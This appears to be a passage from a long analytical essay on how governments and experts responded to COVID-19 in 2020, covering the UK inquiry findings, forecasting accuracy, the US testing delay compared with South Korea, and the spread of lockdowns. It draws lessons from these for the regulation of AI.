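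The general warnings also had a poor record on timing, through nobody's fault. In an account published by the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023), Jeremy Farrar, then head of the Wellcome Trust, a medical research charity, recalled the bird flu that struck Vietnam. It killed roughly 60 percent of the people who caught it but never got much beyond 100 cases. Someone who dismissed every such alarm would have been right several times in a row. On 3 January 2020 Farrar emailed two senior colleagues about the outbreak in China because it felt different to him, though he would not normally have done so for an outbreak so small and distant.

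### From Wuhan to the first lockdowns

Helen Clark, a former prime minister of New Zealand, and Ellen Johnson Sirleaf, a former president of Liberia, led the main international inquiry, the Independent Panel for Pandemic Preparedness and Response. Its report, *COVID-19* (2021), credited doctors in Wuhan with quickly spotting unusual clusters of pneumonia. It criticized the formal procedures for notifying other countries and declaring an emergency as much too slow for a respiratory virus.

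*Did LessWrong call covid 19 early*, a post by Yarrow Bouchard on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a chronology of public warnings from the weeks that followed. Many of the forum's users are close to the rationalists. The WHO's dates below come from McAndrew and Reich (2022), *An expert judgment model to predict early stages of the COVID-19 pandemic*, and the British decisions come from the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary*.

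| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late December 2019 | Doctors in Wuhan notice clusters of unexplained pneumonia | Independent Panel |
| 24–26 January 2020 | In a poll, 37 percent of Americans are very concerned about the virus spreading in their country | Bouchard |
| 30 January | The WHO declares an international emergency, its highest formal alert | McAndrew and Reich |
| 2 February | *The New York Times* reports that many leading specialists think a pandemic likely | Bouchard |
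| 21–27 February | Italy locks down the first affected areas | Bouchard |
| 25 February | The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) warns of severe disruption to everyday life; San Francisco declares an emergency | Bouchard |
| 26 February | Canada's health minister advises people to stock up on food and medicine | Bouchard |
| 11 March | The WHO calls the outbreak a pandemic | McAndrew and Reich |
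| 13 March | The United States declares a national emergency | Bouchard |
| 16 March | The UK advises people to keep their distance and isolate if ill | UK Covid-19 Inquiry |
| 23 March | The UK imposes a lockdown | UK Covid-19 Inquiry |

So the warning was public by the first days of February. The WHO issued its highest alert almost six weeks before it called the outbreak a "pandemic", and most Western countries imposed restrictions around when it used that word.

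### What the inquiries found about lost time

UN News' *Top COVID probe urges bold overhaul of pandemic prevention measures* reported that the Independent Panel called February 2020 a lost month. In the panel's view, too many countries chose to wait and see, when trying aggressively to contain the virus could have forestalled the pandemic. That is hard to check, because the virus might have spread again from a few countries with poor surveillance. It is much more plausible that a month spent buying equipment and building up testing would have helped. Cyprus Mail's *WHO seeks greater powers to prevent future pandemics* (2021) adds that the panel criticized the failure to restrict travel. But the WHO had advised against travel restrictions when it declared the emergency, so governments that left their borders open were following expert advice.

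Heather Hallett, the retired judge who chairs the UK inquiry, reached the same verdict on February 2020 in her second report, published in November 2025. According to her statement on the *Module 2 Report*, the UK's four governments knew that in a reasonable worst case up to 80 percent of the population would catch the virus and very many would die. If they had introduced the restrictions of 16 March sooner, the lockdown might have been shorter or conceivably unnecessary. Hallett acknowledged that they had little data, were under extreme pressure, and often had no good options.

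Her best-known finding is that England would have had 48 percent fewer deaths in the first wave, or about 23,000 fewer, if the lockdown had begun a week earlier. A week could matter that much because the epidemic was growing exponentially. Neil Ferguson of Imperial College London, who supplied the 48 percent figure, told the UK Covid-19 Inquiry (2023) that the epidemic was doubling every 3.7 to 4.2 days in mid-March, which means it was more than tripling each week.

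The figure of 23,000 is less certain than it looked. In February 2026 the Office for Statistics Regulation's *Presentation of modelling in the Module 2 report* objected to the executive summary's statement that modelling had "established" the reduction. The regulator had also asked Ferguson about the model's assumptions and learned that it moved both the lockdown and the voluntary measures of 16 March forward by a week. The 23,000 is therefore an estimate of the effect of starting voluntary measures on 9 March and locking down on 16 March. In *Ben Connah to Ed Humpherson*, Connah, the inquiry's secretary, conceded that "established" was too definitive but stood by the finding that the lockdown came a week late, which he said rested on all the evidence.

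Other critics distrust the modelling. *Covid inquiry under fire after claim 23,000 lives could have been saved* (Johnston, 2026) reported that Carl Heneghan and Tom Jefferson accused the inquiry of presenting speculation as historical fact. The statisticians Wood, Wit and colleagues (2025) point out that deaths and intensive care occupancy had peaked by 10 April 2020, about a week before policymakers expected. People who die of COVID-19 usually do so around three weeks after infection, so infections may have stopped rising shortly before the lockdown began. If so, voluntary measures did much to stop the rise, and delaying the lockdown caused fewer deaths than the modelling suggests, though the voluntary measures could also have come earlier.

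*Some statistical aspects of the Covid-19 response* (2024) argues that, on any reasonable estimate, the restrictions cost far more per year of life saved than the £30,000 that the British health service is normally willing to pay for a new drug. Someone could accept this and still agree with Krakovna about February, because her complaint was about protective equipment and tests, which are cheap by comparison.

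The case against the British governments is strongest for the autumn of 2020. Scientists had predicted a second wave since early in the pandemic, and testing and data were far better than in the spring. Yet the Welsh government, advised on 5 October to tighten restrictions, did not begin its two-week lockdown until 23 October. England relied on measures that Hallett thought unlikely to work. She called the repetition of the spring's mistakes inexcusable. Scotland, which responded to outbreaks with quick local restrictions, avoided a nationwide lockdown that autumn.

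All four governments did better in 2021, and when the Delta variant arrived they delayed reopening to give the vaccination programme more time. Yudkowsky's law of continued failure fits the autumn of 2020 well but the following summer rather badly. But Hallett found that the governments still had no detailed plan for a variant that could escape immunity, although their advisers had repeatedly named such a variant as the biggest strategic risk.

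### What specialists disputed or got wrong

Ferguson's group published its first estimate of the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die, on 11 February. The committee of modellers that advised the British government did not include such an estimate in its consensus statement until after 1 March, at least 19 days later. Ferguson blamed the delay on the committee's practice of waiting for several independent groups to produce comparable figures, which is a sensible way to do science.

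In early February, newspapers were still reporting a controversy over whether people without symptoms could pass on the virus. This mattered because officials had stopped SARS largely by finding and isolating people who were visibly ill, which does little against a virus that spreads from people who feel fine. Such a virus can also spread unnoticed in a country that tests few people. The UK inquiry found that British decision-makers did not appreciate how far it was spreading undetected, and American officials also missed the spread because their tests were faulty.

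The inquiry concluded that containment had failed in Britain by 12 March, but the government's scientists did not advise a change because they didn't know how widespread the virus was. Pym reported another reason in *England chief medical officer 'wrong' for not abandoning containment*. Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, did not want the UK to be the first country to give up on containment and thought it best to wait for the WHO. He was looking to others before acting, much like the students in the room filling with smoke.

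The BBC reported that Patrick Vallance, then the chief scientific adviser, later said scientists had been wrong to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave over the summer. In mid-March some of the loudest calls for faster action came from scientists in other fields. On 14 March the BBC described an open letter in which 229 scientists, in fields from mathematics to genetics, called for stricter measures immediately. None of them was a leading expert on the spread of disease. Hundreds of behavioural scientists signed another letter disputing the government's reasons for not yet locking down. A minister determined to follow expert advice would still have had to choose between experts who disagreed.

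Many official specialists were slow to recommend masks, even though masks were cheap. In *A Failure, But Not Of Prediction* (2020), Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist whose blog is popular with rationalists, examined why health agencies had told the public not to wear them. He found that the CDC had given the same advice for ten years, which counted against his suspicion that officials had lied to save masks for hospitals. He blamed the standard of proof. Doctors have learned from painful experience to distrust treatments that lack several good randomized trials, and masks had few such trials, so officials treated "not proven" as "doesn't work". Alexander guessed that there was an 80 percent chance that masks helped, and he thought that was enough to justify wearing a piece of cloth. Researchers still dispute how much masks help when whole populations wear them, but he was arguing that they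 were a good bet given what was known at the time.

Official advice about ventilation was slower still. *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025) records that the British government's slogan in September 2020 was "Hands, Face, Space". The government added "Fresh Air" in March 2021, a year after the first lockdown, although opening a window costs almost nothing. When Krakovna reviewed her post after Omicron, many buildings still seemed to be putting a lot of effort into disinfecting surfaces.

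### How well experts forecast the pandemic

Several researchers asked experts for numerical forecasts in early 2020 and later compared them with what happened. Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter (2021), in *How well did experts and laypeople forecast*, surveyed 140 British experts and 2,086 members of the public, nearly all of them between 7 and 12 April. Each person made four forecasts for the end of the year, each with a range they thought had a 75 percent chance of containing the answer.

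| Forecast | Experts' median | Public's median | Outcome | Experts whose range contained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deaths in the UK | 30,000 | 20,000 | 75,346 | 36% |
| Infections in the UK | 4 million | 250,000 | about 6.4 million | 40% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, worldwide | 10 | 50 | 4.55 | 42% |
| Deaths per 1,000 infections, UK | 9.5 | 40 | 11.8 | 57% |

Well-calibrated forecasters would have scored about 75 percent in the last column. The experts were overconfident, though much less so than the public, whose ranges contained the answer between 8 and 20 percent of the time. The outcomes for infections and fatality rates are estimates. Most of the experts were statisticians or modellers recruited through social media, and only 19 were epidemiologists, so these results do not measure how well ministers' advisers forecast.

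McAndrew and Reich surveyed a more specialized group, 41 Americans who model infectious disease, and began earlier, on 18 February. In each of 13 weekly surveys, they averaged the participants' probabilities into one forecast. The first four forecasts of the coming week's cases were too low by 51 percent on average, and the rest were close. The group also underestimated American deaths in 2020. Its central forecasts ranged from about 150,000 to just over 250,000, and the true figure was 336,802.

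But the modellers recognized how uncertain they were, and all of their forecasts for cases and deaths came with ranges wide enough to contain the outcome. On 16 March they gave a 45 percent chance of more than 250,000 American deaths by the end of the year. McAndrew and Reich sent the results to state and federal health agencies every week.

Generalist forecasters did worse on at least one question. Alexander reports that on 20 February the superforecasters, whom the psychologist Philip Tetlock had selected for their record of accurate predictions, gave a 3 percent chance of 200,000 cases within a month. Cases did reach 200,000 in that time. Stock markets had been at record highs the week before the forecast.

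Earlier mistakes had been overestimates. Recchia and colleagues cite an analysis of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in which only 37 percent of published predictions came within 50 percent of the true number of deaths. Four of the seven best-case scenarios were worse than what happened. An official who remembered this had some reason to discount the next set of alarming projections.

### Whether rationalists saw it sooner

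On 27 February 2020 the rationalist blogger Jacob Falkovich, in *Seeing the Smoke*, told readers they had permission to prepare. The title refers to an experiment in which people in a room filling with smoke were less likely to report it when others around them did nothing. Falkovich thought most people already had the facts they needed and were waiting for someone else to act first. He had sold a tenth of his shares ten days earlier and started buying respirators and beans. He complained that journalists were still comparing the virus with seasonal flu, and gave rationality some credit for teaching people to do better. LessWrong republished the essay the next day.

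He put the virus's death rate at 2 percent, twenty times that of flu. A reader pointed to the cruise ship *Diamond Princess*, where 6 of 706 infected people had died, or 0.85 percent. The later estimate for the UK, about 1.2 percent, is between the two.

An earlier warning came in late January, when Matthew Barnett, who later checked Yudkowsky's claims about Japan, wrote on the Effective Altruism Forum that the outbreak had a more than 2 percent chance of killing over 50 million people within a year. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were giving similar odds, according to a reader. Far fewer than 50 million people died that year, but that is little evidence against a forecast of 2 percent.

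LessWrong had only six posts related to the virus up to 20 February, one of them about washing hands, according to *Has LessWrong been a good early alarm bell for the pandemic?*, a post on the forum. The number rose sharply only after 27 February, and the post concluded that the site had lagged the stock market by about a week. Some users replied that they had been preparing for weeks and hadn't thought to write about it. An emergency department worker in Australia found that reading LessWrong made it possible to predict the hospital's policies two or three days ahead. On 26 February Wei Dai suggested that it might not be too late to bet on falling shares. One reader who sold the next morning lost his nerve over the weekend and made about 3 percent.

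Bouchard says the foresight that the community takes pride in is a complete myth. The essay that LessWrong promoted came three days after the CDC's warning and nearly four weeks after *The New York Times* had quoted specialists who expected a pandemic. On 25 February, users discussed when an organization in their community should cancel a workshop, and the top answer relied on the CDC's guidance.

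This is a useful corrective, but it compares the forum with the most alarmed voices elsewhere. Other coverage in February was reassuring, and on February 13 the news site Vox ran a piece mocking people in Silicon Valley for worrying. The January poll is also weak evidence that the public was ahead, because many respondents said they were worried about Ebola and Zika too. Nobody polled LessWrong users, so a fair comparison isn't possible. Rationalists were probably some days ahead of most laypeople and some institutions, but behind the specialists quoted in early February.

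Several of them have written about what they missed. Alexander gave himself a B minus. He had prepared half-heartedly in mid-February, and in his 2 March post, *Coronavirus* (2020), he suggested that readers stock up on food but asked them not to let him overrule government agencies. In *On “armchair epidemiology”*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2020) apologized to a friend who had written to him on 4 February. He had been too afraid of ridicule to warn her properly, and both her parents later caught the virus. David Manheim, who had pushed for better pandemic forecasting for years, admitted in *A Personal (Interim) COVID-19 Postmortem* that he made few forecasts about COVID-19 until at least mid-March. Yudkowsky did not foresee lockdowns.

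Gregory Lewis, a biosecurity researcher with a medical background, said in April 2020 that many effective altruists, a group that overlaps with the rationalists, had been well ahead of most non-experts in recognizing the threat. But he criticized them for then making confident pronouncements about epidemiology without consulting the textbooks. Dominic Cummings, then the prime minister's chief adviser, has credited rationalists with convincing him that British policy had to change. Bouchard doubts this because scientists were still pleading for stricter measures two weeks after the posts in question. Even if Cummings is right, his account shows that he read the rationalists' blogs, not that they were the first to give the warning.

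### Prediction and action

Alexander argues that the main failure was waiting for proof of a pandemic instead of preparing for the risk of one. If superforecasters and the stock market both missed the pandemic, predicting it in mid-February was very hard. But people only needed to notice that there was perhaps a 10 percent chance of a catastrophe and act accordingly. He praises the journalist Kelsey Piper, who wrote on 6 February that a nightmare pandemic was unlikely but possible and went on to advise people to buy supplies, which was good advice even though her forecast was wrong.

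A precaution is worth taking if its cost is less than the probability of disaster times the loss the precaution would avert. Suppose a stock of masks costs 1 unit and would avert losses of 50 in a pandemic. It is worth buying if the probability of a pandemic is above 2 percent. A precaution that costs 10 and averts the same losses needs a probability above 20 percent. A reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Seeing the Smoke* cited a Metaculus forecast of a 19 percent chance that the virus would spread very widely. At that probability, either precaution would avert an expected loss of 9.5, which is enough to justify the masks but slightly too little to justify the more expensive measure.

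A government that follows this rule will often look foolish. In 2014 the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci, another of Alexander's examples, warned about Ebola in much the same terms as she later did about COVID-19. She quoted a CDC projection of up to a million cases, but there were about 30,000. Alexander doesn't count this as a mistake, and he is right that it was worth preparing. But every false alarm costs money, and people may stop listening after a few. Governments can afford stockpiles and laboratories that turn out not to be needed, but they can't close schools every time there is a 10 percent chance of a pandemic.

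Some of the failure came from bad estimates. In the second week of March, British scientists misjudged how far the virus had already spread, and a better decision rule would not have corrected that error. But Alexander's diagnosis of a failure to act seems right for February, at least for measures with small downsides, because even the low forecasts were high enough to justify them. It fits the autumn of 2020 even better, when the forecast was good and governments still acted late.

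For AI, acting under uncertainty matters more than forecasting, because experts are unlikely to agree in time. Soares expects AGI to ruin humanity, while other researchers think the danger is negligible. COVID-19 cases were doubling every four days, which settled most of the argument about the virus's severity within weeks. AI risk has no comparable evidence that everyone can see, so a government that waits for consensus may wait until AGI arrives, as Krakovna feared. Someone who puts the risk at only a few percent should still want inexpensive precautions, such as testing AI systems for dangerous abilities before their release.

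A worldwide halt to AGI development is much more expensive, and whether it would be justified depends heavily on whose probability estimate is right. AI researchers also disagree about which precautions would work. This problem hardly arose in February 2020, when experts who disagreed about the odds of a pandemic could mostly agree that hospitals would need protective equipment if one came.

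## The delay of coronavirus testing in the United States

Testing was one of the cheap precautions available in February 2020, and it was Yudkowsky's main example of a government doing exactly the wrong thing. He said that the FDA, which regulates medical products, had banned hospitals' own tests, and Soares described a ban on private tests. Both accounts are partly right, but they leave out that the CDC had sent out test kits that many laboratories couldn't use. An FDA rule then kept other laboratories from filling the gap.

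### Why the kits failed

The fullest account of the kits is *CDC's Internal Control Weaknesses Led to Its Initial COVID-19 Test Kit Failure* (2023), an audit by the Office of Inspector General of the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), to which both agencies belong. China published the genome of the virus on 10 January 2020, and the CDC designed, made and distributed a kit within four weeks. The job fell to a research laboratory with two or three scientists, a budget of at most $300,000 a year and no manufacturing procedures. On 15 January its lead scientist asked for about 20 more people and eventually got about 13, some part-time. CDC staff remembered the scientist pleading for help from other parts of the agency, which were trying to keep their own teams together.

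A test kit contains reagents that detect the virus. The CDC had no virus samples to check the reagents against, so it also needed artificial viral material. Its laboratories normally avoid making the two in the same place at the same time, because a trace of viral material in the reagents can make a clean sample look infected. But outside manufacturers couldn't supply the material for at least two weeks, so one CDC laboratory made both, with extra precautions. Meanwhile, staff were using about four inconsistent versions of the quality control procedures, and the CDC shipped the kits before finishing its checks on them.

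The CDC later concluded that contamination had caused false positives and that a design flaw might also have caused them. An FDA official who visited in February thought the design was sound. In either case, the weakness predated the pandemic. The CDC had written a quality manual for its infectious disease laboratories in 2013 but never made its divisions adopt it, mainly because of the cost. BuzzFeed News, drawing on internal documents, blamed decades of neglect by Congress, past administrations and the agency's own leaders.

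### What the FDA prohibited

On 4 February the health secretary declared that the emergency justified emergency use authorizations. These let the FDA permit a test on weaker evidence than usual. The developer must show that the test may be effective and that its likely benefits outweigh its risks. The FDA authorized the CDC's kit the same day, one day after receiving the complete application.

In ordinary times, the FDA had generally not enforced its review requirements against laboratories that designed and ran their own tests. For COVID-19, it expected these laboratories to get authorization for their tests before using them. A declaration meant to speed up testing therefore tightened the rules for hospitals with capable laboratories.

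From 4 to 29 February, no American laboratory could use a COVID-19 test of its own design on patients without the FDA's authorization, and until 29 February only the CDC's test had been authorized. The requirement applied to state public health laboratories as well as private ones, so "private" is the wrong word. "Ban" fairly describes the effect, which lasted 25 days, but the FDA did not single out hospitals or forbid them to apply for authorization.

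Applying for emergency use authorization was hard. According to the HHS Office of Inspector General's *FDA Repeatedly Adapted Emergency Use Authorization Policies* (2022), many laboratories didn't know that they could apply. Those that knew had to validate their tests, but few could get samples from infected patients. The FDA had also long required applications on paper and began accepting them by email only that month. One developer told the inspectors that before 29 February the obstacles were so high that it could not apply "and thus had no testing".

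On 29 February the FDA began allowing laboratories qualified for complex testing to use their own tests before receiving authorization. A laboratory had to validate its test, notify the FDA, and apply for authorization within 15 business days. Commercial manufacturers got a similar arrangement on 16 March.

### Why the FDA took 19 days to react

The FDA heard about the faulty kits on 10 February, when the CDC reported that ten public health laboratories were having trouble with one component. Two days later the number had risen to 26. Both agencies suspected a manufacturing fault and began having contractors make replacements. This was a reasonable first response, but they did little else for almost three weeks.

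The FDA had assumed that dozens of public laboratories could still test. It normally talks to the developer of a test, in this case the CDC, and not to the laboratories using it. It learned from the press that something was wrong. When it asked on 21 February, the CDC replied that only seven public health laboratories were using the kit. The CDC said these and its own laboratory in Atlanta were meeting the country's needs, but there was too little testing for anyone to know what those needs were.

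On 24 February, the association representing public health laboratories asked the FDA to let some of its members use their own tests. The FDA changed its policy five days later. It moved quickly once it understood the problem, but the epidemic was growing fast. If the American epidemic was doubling every four days, as the British one was in mid-March, it grew about 27-fold in the 19 days after the first report.

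The FDA hired the consulting firm Booz Allen Hamilton to review its work. The resulting *Emergency Use Authorization Assessment* defends the agency by citing supply shortages, an unprecedented number of applications and inexperienced developers. It also reports that the FDA approached experienced developers in January to interest them in making a test. But most of the applications arrived after the policy changed, so their number explains little of the delay in February.

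The FDA's better argument is that many of the tests laboratories designed themselves had quality problems. When it later examined 125 applications for such tests, it found problems with design or validation in 82. Of the first seven laboratories to use the new policy, one withdrew its test because of contamination and three others had problems with theirs. Yudkowsky had called the hospitals' tests well established, but this was true only of the technique. Tests for this virus were new, and laboratories often got them wrong at first. The CDC also got its test wrong at first, even though its kit had passed the FDA's review.

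### South Korea over the same weeks

South Korea found its first case on the day the CDC confirmed the first American case. Most of the Korean dates below come from Park, Kim and Lee (2025), *Optimal Timing for Expanding Diagnostic Laboratories, South Korea*. All three work for the country's disease control agency, so they are describing their own employer's success. The test counts come from *Effective Control of COVID-19 in South Korea*.

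| Date in 2020 | United States | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| 20 January | First confirmed case | First confirmed case |
| 28–29 January | | The disease agency invites applications from kit makers and publishes its own test method |
| 4 February | The FDA authorizes the CDC's kit | Regulators authorize the first commercial kit |
| 7 February | | 47 medical institutions start testing |
| 10–12 February | Reports of faulty kits rise from 10 laboratories to 26 | |
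| 20–21 February | The FDA learns that seven public health laboratories are using the kit | Testing of about 9,000 members of a church in Daegu begins |
| 26 February | 426 people tested so far; the FDA lets laboratories leave out the faulty component | 46,127 people tested so far |
| 29 February | The FDA lets qualified laboratories test before it reviews them | |

By 26 February, South Korea had tested roughly 700 times as many people per capita as the United States. Part of the gap reflects the outbreak in Daegu, which gave South Korea an obvious reason to test. Japan, which is not subject to FDA rules, had tested only 1,846 people, so a country could fall far behind without them.

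But South Korea had built much of its capacity before the Daegu outbreak. Park and colleagues write that capacity rose from 2,000 tests a day to 20,000 once medical institutions joined. *Response to COVID-19 in South Korea and implications for lifting stringent interventions* reports slower growth, from 3,000 tests a day on 7 February to between 15,000 and 20,000 by the end of March. Even at 3,000 tests a day, South Korea could test about seven times as many people in one day as the United States had tested in total by 26 February.

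South Korea also required private institutions to use approved kits, but its authorities handled approval differently. They called in about 20 companies, told them what they knew about the virus and promised a fast decision. Approving kits without clinical validation was risky, but the authorities first compared each kit's performance with that of the disease agency's own method. Institutions had to complete training and pass a proficiency test before they could start testing. FDAnews reports that the FDA later studied the Korean approach and found that the Koreans had inspected manufacturers' quality systems and tested the kits themselves. The FDA had done no such inspections for emergency authorizations and had accepted the manufacturers' own performance data.

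South Korea had learned this from a failure. In 2015 an outbreak of Middle East respiratory syndrome (MERS), a more lethal coronavirus disease, infected 186 people there. No approved test kits existed, and the government at first did all the testing itself. Hospitals joined only on 6 June, when the number of patients was already falling. Afterwards the country created an emergency authorization system and a standing forum for officials and private experts. Expanding testing to private laboratories took about 60 days when the country first used the system, for Zika in 2016, and 10 days for COVID-19. So a limited disaster did lead one government to fix the relevant weakness, though it helped that the next danger was similar and that the Zika and COVID-19 tests used the same technique.

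### How much difference the rule made

Lifting the rule sooner would have helped, but perhaps less than Yudkowsky's account suggests. Only seven laboratories took up the new policy in its first week, though 65 had done so by late March. Seven more would have doubled the number of public health laboratories testing on 21 February, and some of the new ones might have handled far more samples. But most developers could not get good validation material until mid-to-late March, whatever the FDA allowed.

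The repaired kits came in much larger numbers, with contractors releasing over a million tests in the first week of March and over five million in the second. Yet health officials told members of Congress on 12 March that the country had carried out only about 11,000 tests, according to The Nation's *How South Korea Triumphed, and the US Floundered, Over the Pandemic*. Shortages of swabs and chemicals also emerged that month, and the national stockpile held neither. The rule was one of several bottlenecks, but in the second half of February it was the one the government could have removed with an announcement.

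### Did central control serve data collection?

One LessWrong commenter defended the restriction on other grounds, arguing that private testing might have drawn people away from public sites, which may have been the military's only source of data on a poorly understood virus. The government reviews do not support this. They describe an agency that was worried about inaccurate tests and was waiting for the CDC to repair its kit.

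The facts also fit the theory badly. An agency protecting a source of data would presumably have known how many laboratories were supplying the data, but the FDA was surprised to hear that there were seven. The reviews do mention one kind of data that depended on authorization. Developers with an authorization had to report suspected false results, but laboratories testing under the new policy did not have to until they received one. Those reports are about whether the tests work, though, and the FDA could have required them without delaying the tests.

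### Which cause of inadequacy fits

Bad equilibria, which Yudkowsky considered the most important of his three causes, fit the testing delay worst. In a bad equilibrium, nobody can improve matters by acting alone, but the FDA improved them on its own on 29 February by changing one policy.

Asymmetric information looks more promising as an explanation, but in Yudkowsky's sense it requires that the person who knows can't prove it. The laboratories knew that the kits had failed and the FDA did not know how widely, though a letter was enough to show it. The used-car problem does explain why the FDA reviews tests at all. Hospitals will say that their tests work whether or not they do, and since 82 of 125 tests had faults, those claims were weak evidence.

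The remaining cause, that the people who decide are not the people who benefit, fits parts of the CDC's failure. Managers who lent staff to the struggling laboratory would have weakened their own teams, while the benefit would have gone to the whole country. It may also fit the FDA, since people tend to blame a regulator more for allowing a bad test than for delaying a good one. But the inspectors' findings don't show that fear of blame drove the decision. Much of the delay had a simpler cause, since everyone relied on a single supplier and nobody had planned for its failure.

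### What it implies for a regulator of AI

The episode supports Yudkowsky's prediction in one respect, because a rule meant to protect patients held back the tests that would have shown where the virus was. He was wrong to present the rule as a decision made in response to the pandemic, since the FDA was mostly applying its standard emergency procedure. The agency also corrected the mistake within weeks.

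The FDA then made the opposite mistake with antibody tests, which look for past infection. On 16 March it allowed them onto the market without authorization. By the end of April there were 164 commercial antibody tests, many inaccurate or falsely advertised. In May the FDA began requiring manufacturers to apply for authorization, and by November it had removed 167 antibody tests from its list of permitted tests. Both mistakes fit Yudkowsky's rule, but the ordinary difficulty of trading speed against accuracy could also explain them.

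Ngo's alternative lesson was that governments will restrict new technology even at colossal expense. The FDA did restrict new tests by default, but it relented 25 days later, when the harm from waiting had become obvious. If AI regulators behave the same way, they could keep a restriction while few people feel its harms, but drop it when a government thinks it urgently needs the technology, for example because a rival country is ahead.

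Both readings also leave out the legal default. The FDA could keep tests off the market by doing nothing, because developers needed its permission. An equally slow AI regulator would stop almost every release if the law required permission first, but almost none if developers could go ahead until the regulator objected. Anyone who hopes that bureaucratic caution will slow dangerous AI therefore needs a law requiring permission to be in force beforehand.

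Such a law could still repeat the mistake of February 2020 if it also restricted testing for danger. If only one official body may test AI systems for dangerous abilities and its tests turn out to be faulty, outside researchers who might do better would have no right to try. The inspector general proposed certifying capable laboratories before the next epidemic so that they could start testing at once, and a government could do the same for people who test AI systems. The FDA's other practice, allowing products first and removing the bad ones later, would work less well for AI. The FDA could withdraw an antibody test after a few weeks of wrong results, but if Yudkowsky is right about AGI, nobody will get the chance to withdraw an AGI.

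## Lockdowns and the differences between countries

Lockdowns are the best evidence that governments can do far more than the pessimists expected. The FDA's testing rule was an old procedure that one agency was slow to change, whereas lockdowns were new to almost every government that ordered one. They were also hugely expensive, and most came within a few weeks. Yudkowsky told Ngo that he hadn't realized they were an option.

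### How lockdowns spread

The main record of lockdowns is the Oxford COVID-19 Government Response Tracker, for which Thomas Hale and others at Oxford coded the policies of more than 180 countries. Our World in Data's *Stay-at-home requirements during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2025) explains its scale for stay-at-home rules. A country scores 0 if it has no rule, 1 if it only recommends staying in, 2 if people must stay in except for exercise, groceries and other essential trips, and 3 if there are almost no exceptions. The Oxford team also combined closures and other restrictions into a stringency index from 0 to 100.

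Phillips, Zhang and Petherick (2021), in *A year of living distantly*, used these data to follow the first twelve months. At the beginning of March 2020, 90 percent of countries had an index of 25 or less. By the end of the month, 90 percent were between 45 and 95. In April almost 70 percent had a compulsory stay-at-home order or curfew. This includes some fairly mild cases, because Phillips and colleagues counted an order that applied anywhere in a country, and counted Zimbabwe's night curfew along with Rwanda's militarized lockdown. Boston Review's *How Did We Fare on COVID-19* puts the number of people under some form of quarantine in early April at 3.9 billion, half the world's population.

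Most countries tightened their rules before they had recorded any deaths from the virus, which is evidence against the view that governments never act until their own citizens are dying. But they could all see people dying in Italy. An AI disaster in one country might move other governments to act in the same way, if they still had time.

Countries also introduced the measures in much the same order, usually starting with information campaigns and travel controls, then school closures and bans on public events, with stay-at-home orders among the last. In *Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues (2020) looked at five common measures in the mostly rich democracies of the OECD. Four of the five spread to about 80 percent of those countries within two weeks in March, although the countries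 differed widely in their hospitals, populations and how far the virus had spread.

Sebhatu and colleagues concluded that governments were strongly influenced by what other countries had already done, especially nearby ones. A minister who acts when the neighbours do can't be accused of lagging behind them. Stronger democracies were slower to restrict people but more influenced by their neighbours' choices. As a result, some countries probably locked down too early for their own epidemic and others too late. By June 2020, 72 countries had eased their precautions without ever reporting more than 50 cases a day.

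Neighbours also catch the virus from each other, so similar timing doesn't prove that they were copying. *Decision-Making in the Dark* (Curini, Daniele and Stanig, 2025) provides better evidence, using data on OECD countries from January 2020 to March 2022. It finds that countries tended to tighten their rules when their neighbours did, but finds no detectable effect when neighbours relaxed theirs. If governments had only been responding to shared waves of infection, relaxation should have spread as well. *Policy emulation and government intervention*, a think-tank article from ECAEF, adds that countries copied those closest to them, whether or not those countries had contained the virus.

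Government policies diverged from May 2020. The middle half of countries were within 17 points of each other on the stringency index at the start of April, and within 30 points by mid-June. In Europe the share of countries with a stay-at-home order fell from over 60 percent to 5 percent, while in the Americas it stayed around 60 percent for months. Panama, Colombia and Peru allowed women to leave home on some days and men on others.

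### Hanson's world elite

The economist Robin Hanson saw the convergence of early 2020 as a sign of something unhealthy. In *The World Forager Elite*, he asks why competing countries so often regulate in the same way. His examples include aviation, the radio spectrum and human cloning. Many people had expected China to defy the consensus on cloning, but it didn't.

By Hanson's account, public health authorities in February 2020 were still planning to treat the virus like others of recent decades. Then elites around the world discussed it and decided it needed lockdowns and masks, and most of the authorities quickly gave in. He compares this to a band of foragers, who gossip about a problem until they agree and then all do the same thing, because anyone who refuses loses status. A regulator who fails after departing from the consensus gets far more blame than one who fails while doing what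 everyone else did. He concludes that policy varies much more over time than between countries, and that the world runs far too few experiments. For example, nobody was allowed to run even a small trial of variolation, deliberately infecting people with a low dose.

The copying studies support Hanson's claim about the fear of blame. They fit less well with the idea of a single world elite, which should not be influenced much by which countries share a border. Hanson also writes that no strong new evidence had appeared when the authorities changed their minds, but northern Italy's hospitals were filling up at about that time, which was strong evidence of what an unchecked outbreak does to a rich country. Policy also varied between countries after April, even though this was the topic elites were discussing most.

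If Hanson is even partly right, governments could suddenly change their minds about AI together, without negotiating a treaty. They could also be complacent together for years, and the specialists might have little influence on either outcome.

### The dispute over benefits and costs

Estimates of how many deaths lockdowns prevented vary widely. In a 2020 paper in *Nature*, Seth Flaxman and colleagues estimated that government measures prevented about 3.1 million deaths in eleven European countries by 4 May. The economists Jonas Herby, Lars Jonung and Steve Hanke pooled other studies of the same spring and concluded that the average lockdown in Europe and the United States reduced COVID-19 deaths by only about 3.2 percent.

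Much of the gap comes from what each team compares lockdowns with. Flaxman's model attributes the fall in transmission to government measures, so its alternative is a Europe in which people carry on as normal while millions die. Herby and his co-authors compare lockdowns with a policy of little more than recommendations, under which frightened people would have stayed at home anyway. (Critics also dispute which studies they included and how they weighted them.)

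People stayed at home even without orders to do so. Austan Goolsbee and Chad Syverson used mobile phone records to compare American businesses on either side of county and state borders, where the legal restrictions differed. Visits fell by 60 percent, and the orders explained only 7 percentage points of that. This reduces both the benefits and the economic costs attributable to the orders, since most of the lost customers would have stayed away without them.

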